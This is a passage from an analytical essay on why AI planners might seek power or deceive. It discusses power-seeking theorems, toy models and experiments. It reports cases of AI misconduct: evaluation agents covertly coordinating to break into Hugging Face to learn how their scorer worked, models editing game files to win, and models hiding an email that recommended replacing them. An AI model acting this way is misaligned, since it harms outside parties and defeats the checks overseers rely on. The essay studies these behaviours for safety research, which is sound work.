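The model describes an agent that acts. A related argument is that the danger is already present in the set of plans that would work, before anyone chooses or executes one. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that the danger lies "in the territory itself". Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, gave a fuller version in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The example is an oracle asked for a plan to cure cancer. The argument has four premises.

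1. For a hard task, most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources.
2. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident.
3. A search strong enough to find a working plan will therefore usually find a harmful one, whether the system carries out the plan or prints it.
4. People cannot solve the problem by reading the plans and rejecting the harmful ones.

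The premise about resources depends on how one counts plans. Long plans vastly outnumber short ones, so "most plans" means "most long plans", and those contain detours of every kind, useful or not. But a planner picks the plan with the highest score, rather than a random plan that would work, and the top plans involve acquiring resources only if a shortage of resources limits the score. Such a shortage does limit the agent in the bit universe, which doubles its score by burning its neighbour's cells. One commenter who defends the argument agrees that a system with enough resources for its task would just do the task, but thinks that having enough is rare for anything worth doing. Ngo objected in the same thread that the same argument could be made about winning at chess, where it clearly fails, so it can't be used to work out how hard a task must be before the danger begins.

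The premise about human values is plausible for a planner that samples evenly from all possible plans, but real sources of proposals are far from even. A language model trained on millions of business plans is far more likely to suggest applying for a grant than seizing a laboratory. If it proposes a harmful plan once in a million attempts, picking the best of 1,000 proposals yields a harmful plan at most 0.1% of the time, even if 99% of all workable plans are harmful. This protection disappears when the search is equivalent to comparing millions of proposals, if the harmful plans score higher.

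The argument's strongest step is the next one, which moves from plans to whoever runs the search. An oracle and an agent with the same candidate plans, predictions and criterion select the same plan. But designers can restrict what the search covers. The commenter who defends the argument says chess programs behave well because programmers can describe every legal move and the program considers nothing else. Nobody can write a similar list of acceptable steps for curing cancer.

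If a fraction g of the plans that would work are harmless, a reader who can recognise them has to read 1/g plans on average to find one, which is two plans if g is a half and a million if g is one in a million. The conversation gives reasons to expect a small g but no estimate. A reader who can't recognise a harmful plan can't screen the plans reliably, whatever the value of g.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

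The word "most" also appears in Bostrom's thesis. The Arbital entry *Instrumental convergence* calls a type of strategy convergent if it contains the best policies for most goals that have a short description. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, defined "most" in a way that allows proofs. They took a reward function, swapped its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counted how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

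They worked with Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the horizon by making a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. They define a state's *power* as the best total reward an agent could collect from there on, averaged over possible reward functions and rescaled to keep it finite. They exclude the state's own reward because power concerns what the agent can still bring about.

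A small decision tree shows how the counting works.

```
start --> off           (remains off)
start --> on --> on     (waits)
              --> A     (remains in A)
              --> B     (remains in B)
```

Turning off allows one future, while staying on allows several, including one with the same shape as staying off. Turner and colleagues prove that in such cases, at every discount rate, at least as many of the swapped reward functions favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one. The theorem also requires that the agent cannot reach either set by some other action.

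"At least as many" can mean a large majority or an even split, depending partly on the horizon. The table shows the results of assigning the listed rewards to the four states after the start in all 24 possible orders.

| Rewards for the four states | Short horizon (γ = 0.1) | Long horizon (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 12 favour on, 12 off | 18 favour on, 6 off |
| One state worth 1, the others 0 | 18 favour on, 6 off | 18 favour on, 6 off |
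| One state worth 0, the others 1 | 6 favour on, 6 off, 12 tied | 6 favour on, 6 off, 12 tied |

With four different rewards, a short-sighted agent mostly compares the immediate rewards of "on" and "off", so half of the functions favour each. A patient agent can wait for the best of three states, so 18 of the 24 functions favour staying on. If only one state has any value, shortening the horizon doesn't weaken the tendency to stay on, because no immediate reward competes with even a heavily discounted later one. In this example, valuing few outcomes therefore strengthens the tendency to keep options open. An agent that finds nearly everything satisfactory shows no tendency either way.

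*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the result from perfect planners to any way of deciding that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems. It predicts that they tend to seek power for most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. This condition matters because training on a reward does not guarantee a system that plans to maximise it.

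### What survives the objections

The theorems concern keeping options open, most clearly by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would acquire resources at other people's expense, and only for γ close to 1. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it.

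In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the tree above had ten Dreamland rooms in place of "off", a patient agent would prefer Dreamland under 10 of every 13 ways of placing the best reward. Either most agents would really go there, which gives designers an easy way to neutralise them, or they would treat all the rooms as much the same, and then counting states is weak evidence about shutdown too. The objection succeeds against any forecast based on the count alone, because such a forecast depends on how finely someone divides up the states.

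He also doubts that we can learn about real systems by swapping reward functions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had the opposite values. Training likewise selects some objectives over others, so the share of possible objectives that favour power is not the probability that a trained system will have one of them. This is right, but it doesn't affect the bit universe, where the criterion is fixed in advance and the agent burns its neighbour's cells because doing so raises its score on that criterion.

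Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the thesis without assuming discounted rewards or separate regions. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and are not indifferent between all outcomes, but assumes we know almost nothing else about their final goals. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over final outcomes. The agents he considers are more likely to choose one option over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If an option extends what an agent can do in every direction, as money or computing power sometimes does, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

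Most real options are not nested in this way, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can cover all of them. For example, with four possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any single outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth.

| Expected score | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
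|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which option gives an agent more useful power depends on its goal, so someone who doesn't know the goal can't predict the choice. Absolute or nearly absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do at least about as well as in any other position, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting the behavior of a system with a good chance of dominating the world than that of one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Even a system that could probably dominate may not try if it can already expect a very good outcome or if the attempt would require large sacrifices.

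The philosopher Nate Sharadin has argued that extreme power usually adds little to what a moderate amount can do for a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power does help with many open-ended goals, because there is always more to achieve. They add that a capable system can pursue power alongside more direct means, just as people drink water and also look after their health in other ways. Their first point suggests that Sharadin's argument is stronger for closed-ended goals. A bakery system whose score stops rising at 200 loaves could benefit from a second oven but not from a thousand. Narrowing an objective may therefore reduce how much a system would acquire without removing its reason to acquire resources.

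### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

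About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack began and were active during it, over 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

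Each agent had to obtain a particular piece of data by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete that way. Many agents concluded that their task was one of these and looked for other ways to pass. They could already work out the required data, but they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any answer reached by an unintended route. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR found that learning how the scorer worked seemed to be the stronger motive. OpenAI was not running the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data.

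This objective was narrow by the standards of the five limits, because it concerned one feature of one task, a pass was the highest result, and nothing in the task depended on what happened after the run. The methods used to pursue it included the work of hundreds of other agents and access to another company's computers. The incident is good evidence that a narrow assignment does not keep a system's methods narrow. It also counts against the hope that understanding human norms is enough. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. The agents in July recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most joined anyway. METR also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

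The agents expected to pass only if they had obtained the data in the intended way. This rule restricts the acceptable causal routes, but the agents expected a scorer to enforce it by reading a record, and a record can be misleading. They therefore had reason to make it look convincingly as if they had used the intended route, which made information about the scorer valuable. More generally, if a restriction on routes depends on a check, a system has reason to acquire whatever would help it defeat the check.

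We cannot determine from the incident what caused this behaviour, because nobody ran the same agents with a different objective, a weaker search or a less accurate world model, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. It is also unclear whether each agent was maximising its own score, since some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents wrote of wanting to help their peers, one researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and some agents may have taken requests from others as instructions. METR also relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records and expects that some of their errors remain, though the figures for scale are more reliable than any account of why the agents acted as they did.

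### Which limits weaken the incentive

The bit universe can test the limits one at a time, because an agent has a reason to burn its neighbour's cells only if doing so raises its score. In this version, the agent can burn one cell and flip one cell per region in each step. The energy from a burned cell becomes available one step later. As before, the agent starts with four 0s of its own and no energy.

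| What earns points | Best score without the neighbour's cells | Best score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1 in the agent's own region | 2 | 4 |
| Only the first two of its own cells | 2 | 2 |
| Every 1, after three steps | 2 | 2 |
| Every 1, after five steps | 2 | 4 |
| Every 1, up to a limit of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Every 1, up to a limit of 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Only 1s made with energy from its own region | 2 | 2 |

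Limiting an objective to a small region does not by itself protect anything outside that region. The agent in the first row already scores only one region, which is why it strips the other. Scoring fewer features has a similar effect. An agent that scores only its first two cells needs less energy, but it gets that energy by burning two cells it doesn't score, and its criterion gives it no reason to burn its own cells rather than the neighbour's. Both kinds of limit help only when they make the task small enough for the system's existing resources, and both make everything outside the criterion expendable.

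A short horizon removes the reason to acquire resources that become useful only after it ends. In the example, the neighbour's cells become useful only from the fourth step. How short the horizon must be depends on how quickly resources become useful, and stolen money or computing power can be useful within minutes. A system with a short horizon also disregards later harm, so the bakery system might take out a ruinous loan this morning because the repayments start tomorrow. Training methods that shorten the horizon would have both problems.

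An upper limit removes the incentive to acquire resources if the system can reach the limit with what it already has. If it can't, as with the limit of 3, the incentive remains up to that point. Even when the limit is within reach, uncertainty restores some of the incentive. If the bakery has a 95% chance of selling 200 loaves with one oven and a 99% chance with two, the second oven raises its expected score. A commenter on Raemon's post made the same point about a single game of chess. A sufficiently powerful system could improve its odds by gathering computing power to check its moves, guarding its servers, or drugging its opponent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss a variant that accepts any plan above a threshold, an idea they trace to the economist Herbert Simon. They doubt it is safe, because one easy way to pass the threshold is to build a second, powerful agent that has no such limit.

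Restricting causal routes is the only one of the five limits that addresses the means directly. In the last row of the table, the neighbour's energy is worthless to the agent no matter how much time it has or how high it could otherwise score. This limit is also the hardest to specify in practice. The criterion has to score how a result came about as well as the result itself, the world model has to trace that history correctly, and someone has to decide which routes count. If the designers use a scorer that relies on evidence of the route, they risk the problem that appeared in July.

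When the two scores in the table are equal, the agent no longer has a reason to burn the neighbour's cells, but it has no reason to spare them either, so some of its best plans may still burn them. Any penalty for burning them, however small, is then enough to make it leave them alone, whereas with no limit the penalty has to exceed half a point per cell.

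## Which component leads a system to discover deception?

The agent that burned its neighbour's cells never had to persuade anyone, but a system that misleads people has to predict how they will react. In an example with invented numbers, we can vary the system's model of people, its search power and the scope of its objective.

### A repair plan in eight settings

A system recommends a repair plan to a factory manager, who reads its report and then approves or rejects the plan. An honest report describes a plan that yields an output of 100 if the factory carries it out, and the manager approves it with probability 0.6. A misleading report hides the drawbacks of a plan that yields 90, and the manager approves it with probability 0.95. A rejected plan yields nothing. One candidate report in 10,000 is misleading, and the system always has an honest one to choose. Each component has two settings:

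- *Search power*: the system compares 10 candidates or 100,000.
- *Model of people*: an accurate model knows both approval rates, while a crude one predicts 0.6 for any report.
- *Objective scope*: a narrow criterion scores the plan as if the factory had carried it out, so the manager's decision makes no difference. A broad one scores what actually follows, which is the output multiplied by the chance of approval.

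| Candidates | Model of people | Criterion | Honest report scores | Misleading report scores | Chance that the system misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Crude | Narrow | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 10 | Crude | Broad | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| 10 | Accurate | Narrow | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 10 | Accurate | Broad | 60 | 85.5 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Crude | Narrow | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 100,000 | Crude | Broad | 60 | 54 | 0 |
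| 100,000 | Accurate | Narrow | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 100,000 | Accurate | Broad | 60 | 85.5 | 99.995% |

The system selects a misleading report only if its world model is accurate and its criterion is broad. It also has to find such a report, which rarely happens among 10 candidates and almost always happens among 100,000.

In the last row, nothing malfunctions, every forecast is correct, and the factory's average output rises from 60 to 85.5. But the manager may have rejected plans for reasons the output figure doesn't measure, such as danger to the staff, and the misleading report keeps those reasons from affecting the decision.

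### What each component contributes

The last column of the table follows a simple formula:

**chance of misleading = A × B × (1 − (1 − p)^N)**

A is 1 if the model of people is accurate and 0 if it is crude. B is 1 if the criterion is broad and 0 if it is narrow. N is the number of candidates, and p is the share of them that are misleading, here 0.0001.

Because the factors multiply, the effect of each component depends on the other two. Upgrading any one component from the top row produces no deception, which may lead someone to conclude that the component is harmless. Downgrading any one component from the bottom row almost eliminates deception, which may lead someone to conclude that the component was the cause. Each component's effect averages about 25 percentage points over the four settings of the other two, but in any one setting it is almost always close to 0 or 100.

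The components respond differently to partial limits. As with any rare candidate, the chance of finding a misleading report rises gradually at first as the system searches more candidates. With an accurate model and a broad criterion, the chance is 1% at 100 candidates and 63% at 10,000. It then levels off, so cutting the search from 100,000 candidates to 50,000 still leaves a 99.3% chance.

The model of people works more like a switch. The misleading report scores higher once its predicted approval passes two thirds, because 90 × 2/3 equals the honest report's 60, so the system needs to detect only about 7 of the 35 percentage points in the real approval gap. The criterion has a similar threshold. If the score is a weighted average of the narrow and broad criteria, the misleading report scores higher once the broad one has more than 28% of the weight. Limiting either component would therefore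 achieve nothing here if it stayed above its threshold.

Whether the system chooses deception depends as much on the manager's behaviour as on the system's design. An accurate system with a broad criterion would choose honesty at any level of search if the manager approved more than 85.5% of honest reports, or recognised enough misleading ones to approve fewer than two thirds of them.

*Broad* refers only to causal routes in this example, and widening the criterion in other ways can have the opposite effect. If the broad criterion also subtracted 30 points for leaving the manager with a false belief, the misleading report would score 55.5 and lose. A criterion that counted only the manager's approval would cover fewer features, but the misleading report would win by 0.95 to 0.6. The honest report wins under the narrow criterion in the table only because the misleading report describes a worse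 plan. If both reports described the same plan, they would tie, and a system that broke ties at random would mislead the manager once in 10,000 times, however many candidates it compared.

The crude model does not guarantee honesty either. It is harmless here because it makes the same prediction for every report. If it wrongly predicted that misleading reports would succeed, the system would choose them too, and the manager would catch it more often.

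*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), also treats the causes of deception as factors multiplied together. The three factors are an incentive created in training, the capability to deceive, and a trigger in the circumstances, such as weak supervision. The incentive corresponds roughly to the criterion, and the trigger to a manager who is easy to mislead. Capability combines search power with the world model, so a designer can't use the survey's division to decide which of those two to limit.

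The survey also claims that nobody can remove deception from an advanced model without damaging its core intelligence. The table contains a counterexample, at least in theory. With 100,000 candidates, an accurate model and a narrow criterion, the system keeps all its search power and knowledge of people but never chooses the misleading report. However, it can no longer prefer honest plans that the manager is likely to approve.

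### A planner that spends 1% of its effort on manipulation

In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that writes better plans than humans could, for people to carry out. Ngo accepted that no sharp line separates cooperating with a plan's readers from manipulating them. But he thought a system could do much more of one than the other, for instance if it could output only a short, high-level description. He asked whether developers could bias such a system towards spending 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating its readers.

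Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, he argued, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never completed a single thought about an action that would kill them. He also doubted that a plan is safer because its description is short, since the danger depends on how hard the system had to work to find the plan. His example of a safe high-level plan was a one-line program that prints an instruction to Richard to go and save the world.

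The factory example supports Yudkowsky's point about percentages. Only 0.01% of the candidate reports there are misleading, far less than Ngo's 1%, but a search of 100,000 candidates finds about ten of them, and one is enough. The share would have to be below about one in ten million to keep the chance of choosing a misleading report under 1% in a search that size. If manipulation scores higher, Ngo's 1% would mean about a 10% chance of manipulation with 10 candidates and near-certainty with 1,000.

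The arithmetic supports Ngo more if manipulation takes several linked steps of thought. Suppose it takes five, and the system has an independent 1% chance of turning to each. It would then complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts. But thoughts usually lead to related thoughts. If the first step has a 1% chance and each later step has a 50% chance once the previous one has been taken, the system completes the sequence about once in 1,600 attempts. So the average share of effort is a poor guide to the risk unless we also have some idea of how well the system follows up a promising start.

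Ngo later proposed a better measure: the extra reward from starting to model people compared with the extra reward from getting better at engineering. In the factory, the misleading report adds 25.5 points to the score. To gain as much honestly, the system would have to find a repair plan with an output of 142.5 instead of 100. Manipulation is attractive because the manager's approval limits the score more than the quality of the repair does.

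Yudkowsky objected that people built nuclear power plants using abilities that evolution had favoured for chipping flint tools and outwitting rivals, even though evolution never rewarded them for building power plants. His objection concerns which abilities training produces, including deceptive habits that a system might show without any search at run time. Ngo's measure still helps predict what a search will choose once the system has those abilities.

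### A fatal diagnosis

Even a rule that rewards accurate reports can go wrong if the report affects what it predicts. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky retold an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. Someone asks a planning system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will believe this and commit suicide. The suicide gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction of death come true.

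Yudkowsky used the example to show what might happen if a criterion rewards a system for the accuracy of what it tells people. He added that rewarding only a good final result has the opposite fault, because the system might say something false if believing it led people to that result. Rewarding the user's happiness would push the system toward persuading the user to take drugs.

The diagnosis needs all three components. The system must predict how the patient will react, and its search must reach an answer that few doctors would think of. Its criterion covers very few features of the outcome, but it includes results that come about through the patient's reaction to the report. If the criterion instead scored the report by what would have happened had nobody read it, the answer would lose its high score, because the patient would have lived longer than predicted. The narrow criterion in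 the factory is limited in the same way, since it excludes the report's effects on the manager.

### An experiment with 76,977 people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how several of these components affect real people. They asked 76,977 adults in the UK to rate their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 issues, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

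One condition used a reward model that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies (20 in the last of the three studies), and the participant saw only the one that the reward model rated highest.

Selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 points with the open models, two versions of Meta's Llama. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect without selection at 7.3 points, so the gain was almost a third. The smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI.

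Selection helped the leading commercial models much less. It made no difference in the second study and added 0.80 points in the third. On average it added 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. If so, the number of replies overstates the search power, because choosing among a dozen near-identical replies is little better than taking the first.

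The selection condition changed all three components at once. It raised the number of candidate replies from 1 to 12 or more, introduced a criterion for choosing among them (the change in opinion), and added a model of people to predict that change. The gain of 2.32 points is the joint effect of these changes, and no condition varied the number of replies while holding the reward model fixed.

The effect of selecting a reply at every turn also compounds. Best-of-12 can make any one reply at most 12 times as likely, but over seven replies it can make a whole sequence up to 12^7 (about 36 million) times as likely. A modest search at each turn can therefore favour very unusual conversations, although the measured effect on opinions was only a few points.

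The conditions with personal information come closer to testing only the model of people. Giving the system details about the participant added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. One method gave the reward model the participant's initial opinion, reasons, age, education, politics and other details, while the number of replies and the criterion stayed the same. The other methods put the information into the language model's prompt or training data, which changed the proposal source.

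The small effect suggests that knowing how people in general respond to an argument contributes much more to persuasion than knowing about the individual, so withholding personal details would leave a system with most of its persuasive power.

| Condition | What it changed | Effect on opinions (points) | Change in the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12 replies, open models | Search power, criterion and model of people | +2.32 | −2.22 |
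| Best of 12 or 20 replies, commercial models | The same three | +0.63 | – |
| Personal information | Model of people or proposal source | +0.43 | – |
| Training on 9,270 persuasive conversations, open models | Proposal source | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | Proposal source | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times the training compute, open models | Proposal source, including its knowledge of the world | +1.83 | Upward |
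| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | Training by OpenAI, details unknown | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same instruction, the accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, was 56% rather than 70% in one study and 72% rather than 82% in another. A set of 500 conversations, selected for the combinations of conditions expected to persuade best, moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and 29.7% of the models' claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. Another language model with web access checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

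But persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Among the open models that the researchers trained the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Better knowledge of the world can evidently make an argument more persuasive while correcting its facts.

It is less clear whether any of this was deception. Chen and colleagues call a message deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's own, and the receiver then acts on that belief to the sender's benefit. A model that repeats a mistake it has learned is not deceptive by this definition, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test what the models took to be true. To test whether falsehoods persuade, they told the larger Llama to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, and its effect on opinions fell by 0.73 points, though that fall may be due to chance.

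That is weak evidence, because the model barely followed the instruction, and such a small rise in falsehoods could hardly have had a visible effect. But a second analysis supports the same conclusion. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

The researchers favor the explanation that models persuade by supplying a lot of information, some of it wrong. When they compared different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Selection by the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, so at that rate the extra claims would account for about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have selected for something else that persuades, and we can't tell from the figures whether it was honest.

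The loss of accuracy resembles what happened to the neighbouring region in the bit universe. The selection criterion rewarded changes of opinion and gave accuracy no weight. In the factory, by contrast, the system picks the misleading report because it misleads. The experiment is good evidence that even a search of 12 candidates can make people easier to persuade, but much weaker evidence that such a search discovers lies.

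### Chess engines and language models

A chess engine searches much harder than the systems in that experiment, but it never tries to cheat. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested its programs against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. It limited Stockfish to 1,000, 20,000 or 200,000 nodes (positions examined), with a higher skill setting at each higher limit. None of the paper's programs scored a point against the two stronger versions.

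Language models have cheated after considering far fewer options. In a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, models told to win at chess tampered with the game. Their world model included more than the board, because a language model that has learned about computers can represent the game as a program with files and predict what editing those files would do.

Because the engine considers only legal moves, p is zero in the formula, and no value of N can compensate for that. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. If a programmer added "edit the file that stores the board" to the list and gave the engine a model of the result, the engine would find the winning edit among 31 options. Without that model, the engine could not score the edit even if it were listed. What the world model covers therefore distinguishes the two kinds of system better than the number of candidates does,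 although the systems also differ in their training and available actions.

Coverage alone is not enough to produce cheating. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a game of noughts and crosses to three language models, in a setup similar to the chess study. The model played X against a perfect opponent that already threatened to complete both diagonals. X could block only one, so every legal move led to a loss. Malmqvist listed the files that held the board, the rules and the opponent's program, and told the models they could edit them. Each model named one action, and Malmqvist counted how often they chose to edit a file.

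| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The aim is to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Never consider a move that leads to losing | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Will do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| An evil player whose aim is to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Always finds a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |

Every model had the same description of the files in every condition, but the models almost never tampered when simply told to win, and did so in about three quarters of their replies when the word "creative" was used. The word may have changed the criterion, by implying that any way of winning would count, or the proposal source, by making unusual ideas more likely. When told never to consider a losing move, the models quit the game in more than half of their replies.

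The test is limited because the models only stated what they would do, no real game existed, and the list of editable files was a strong hint. It also did not reproduce the chess result under the simplest instruction. Still, it gives some reason not to treat broad coverage as a sufficient explanation.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) extends the chess result to other tasks and gives some evidence on search. It introduces eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its users did not want. All the leading models tested did so in most of the settings.

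Some of the settings involve deceiving people. In one, a model sorts a user's emails into those to read and those to ignore. One email from a colleague recommends replacing the email assistant with a better one. The researchers measured how much more often the model hid this email than a similar one about replacing an assistant for Slack, a messaging service. In another, a customer service agent could avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers.

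The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before acting, which is the closest these studies come to varying search power. For Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they compared limits of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens, or word fragments. Overall, all six models tested exploited the tasks more often with more reasoning, but for three of them the difference was small enough to be chance. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced the rate. Both Claude models' rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning at all.

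The formula would predict this result if the exploits were easy to find, because when p is large, a few candidates are enough and further search adds little. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included tasks whose exploits required little skill so that weaker models could find them too. The result is therefore weak evidence about exploits that only a long search would find. More reasoning also differs from a larger N, because a model can use reasoning to check whether an action is acceptable as well as to think of new actions.

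A more recent case came about by accident. *CausalGame* (2026) asks AI agents to work out the hidden causes in a simulated world by running experiments. Among the agents that could run commands on the computer they were using, the strongest coding model often probed the simulator's web interface instead of investigating the simulated world. One agent learned from the name of a data field that conditions would change between two stages of the task, though it had collected no evidence of this from its experiments.

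Thirteen models repeated the hidden name of the scenario in their final reports, at rates between 20% and 62%. Stronger models generally did so more often, but they are probably better both at searching and at understanding the computer they run on, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two abilities.

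## Can the three components be separated in a trained model?

Whether a developer can limit one component alone depends on the system's design. A chess programmer can double the number of positions an engine examines without changing its rules or its goal. In a language model, however, one network does all the searching, predicting and evaluating. Training adjusts the network's billions of weights together, so a change meant for one ability usually affects others.

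### A robot planner with separate parts

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of video to turn images into features, lists of numbers that describe a scene. They then trained a second network, the world model, on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the features change when a robot arm moves. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept this design, used recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and built world models ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

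The user gives the robot a picture of the finished task, such as a cup held above the table. The planner then works in five steps:

1. It draws 4,096 random sequences of five movements.
2. The world model predicts the features of the scene after the fifth movement.
3. The criterion adds up the absolute differences between the predicted features and those of the goal picture. A smaller total is better.
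4. The planner keeps the best 20 sequences and draws the next 4,096 from similar ones.
5. After 15 rounds, the arm carries out the first two movements. The planner then looks at the scene again and makes a new plan in 10 rounds.

The first plan takes 61,440 candidates and each later one takes 40,960. Each part has its own setting. The world model predicts the views from a side camera and a wrist camera, but the criterion gives the wrist camera a weight of zero. A designer could widen the criterion by changing that weight. The proposal source is also separate, and it brings in no learned habits because it draws movements at random.

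Zholus and colleagues kept the search settings and the form of the criterion fixed while they changed the size of the world model.

| World model (parameters) | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Each success rate comes from only a few dozen attempts on a real robot, and the improvement is uneven. Still, the same search achieved much more with a better world model. In simulation, no version could push an object towards a target until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. What a system can do can therefore change even when its designer keeps the search and the criterion the same.

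In the two-room task, Singh kept the same weights, planner and 50 episodes and changed only how the goal was constructed. The success rate fell from 84% to 8%, at least partly because the new goals were harder to reach.

Even here the parts are not fully independent. The world model and the criterion use the same features, so neither can account for anything the video network leaves out. Search and the world model also share the available planning time. Assran and colleagues' planner spent 16 seconds on each movement, comparing 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds. With Cosmos, a model that predicts by generating video, 80 candidates per round took four minutes. Each candidate took about 150 times as long, so a designer with a fixed amount of time may have to search less to use a slower model.

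The planning horizon also depends on how the world model was trained. When Zholus and colleagues trained their models to predict two steps ahead, larger models often did worse than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. Larger models did better once the final stage of training used ten-step predictions and sharper images.

### Are separate parts safer?

Yann LeCun, a co-author of V-JEPA 2, proposed a design of this kind in 2022 and has since argued that it would be safer than a language model. Such a system acts only by minimising objective functions that its designers have set. They can add others as guardrails, for example against injuring people, and the planner must account for these in every plan. A language model learns its limits from examples, and users keep finding prompts that get round them.

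The safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in 2023 that nobody knows how to write a cost function that would make a highly capable planner care about people. LeCun's proposal also leaves part of the cost function to a trained module, which could learn something its designers did not intend.

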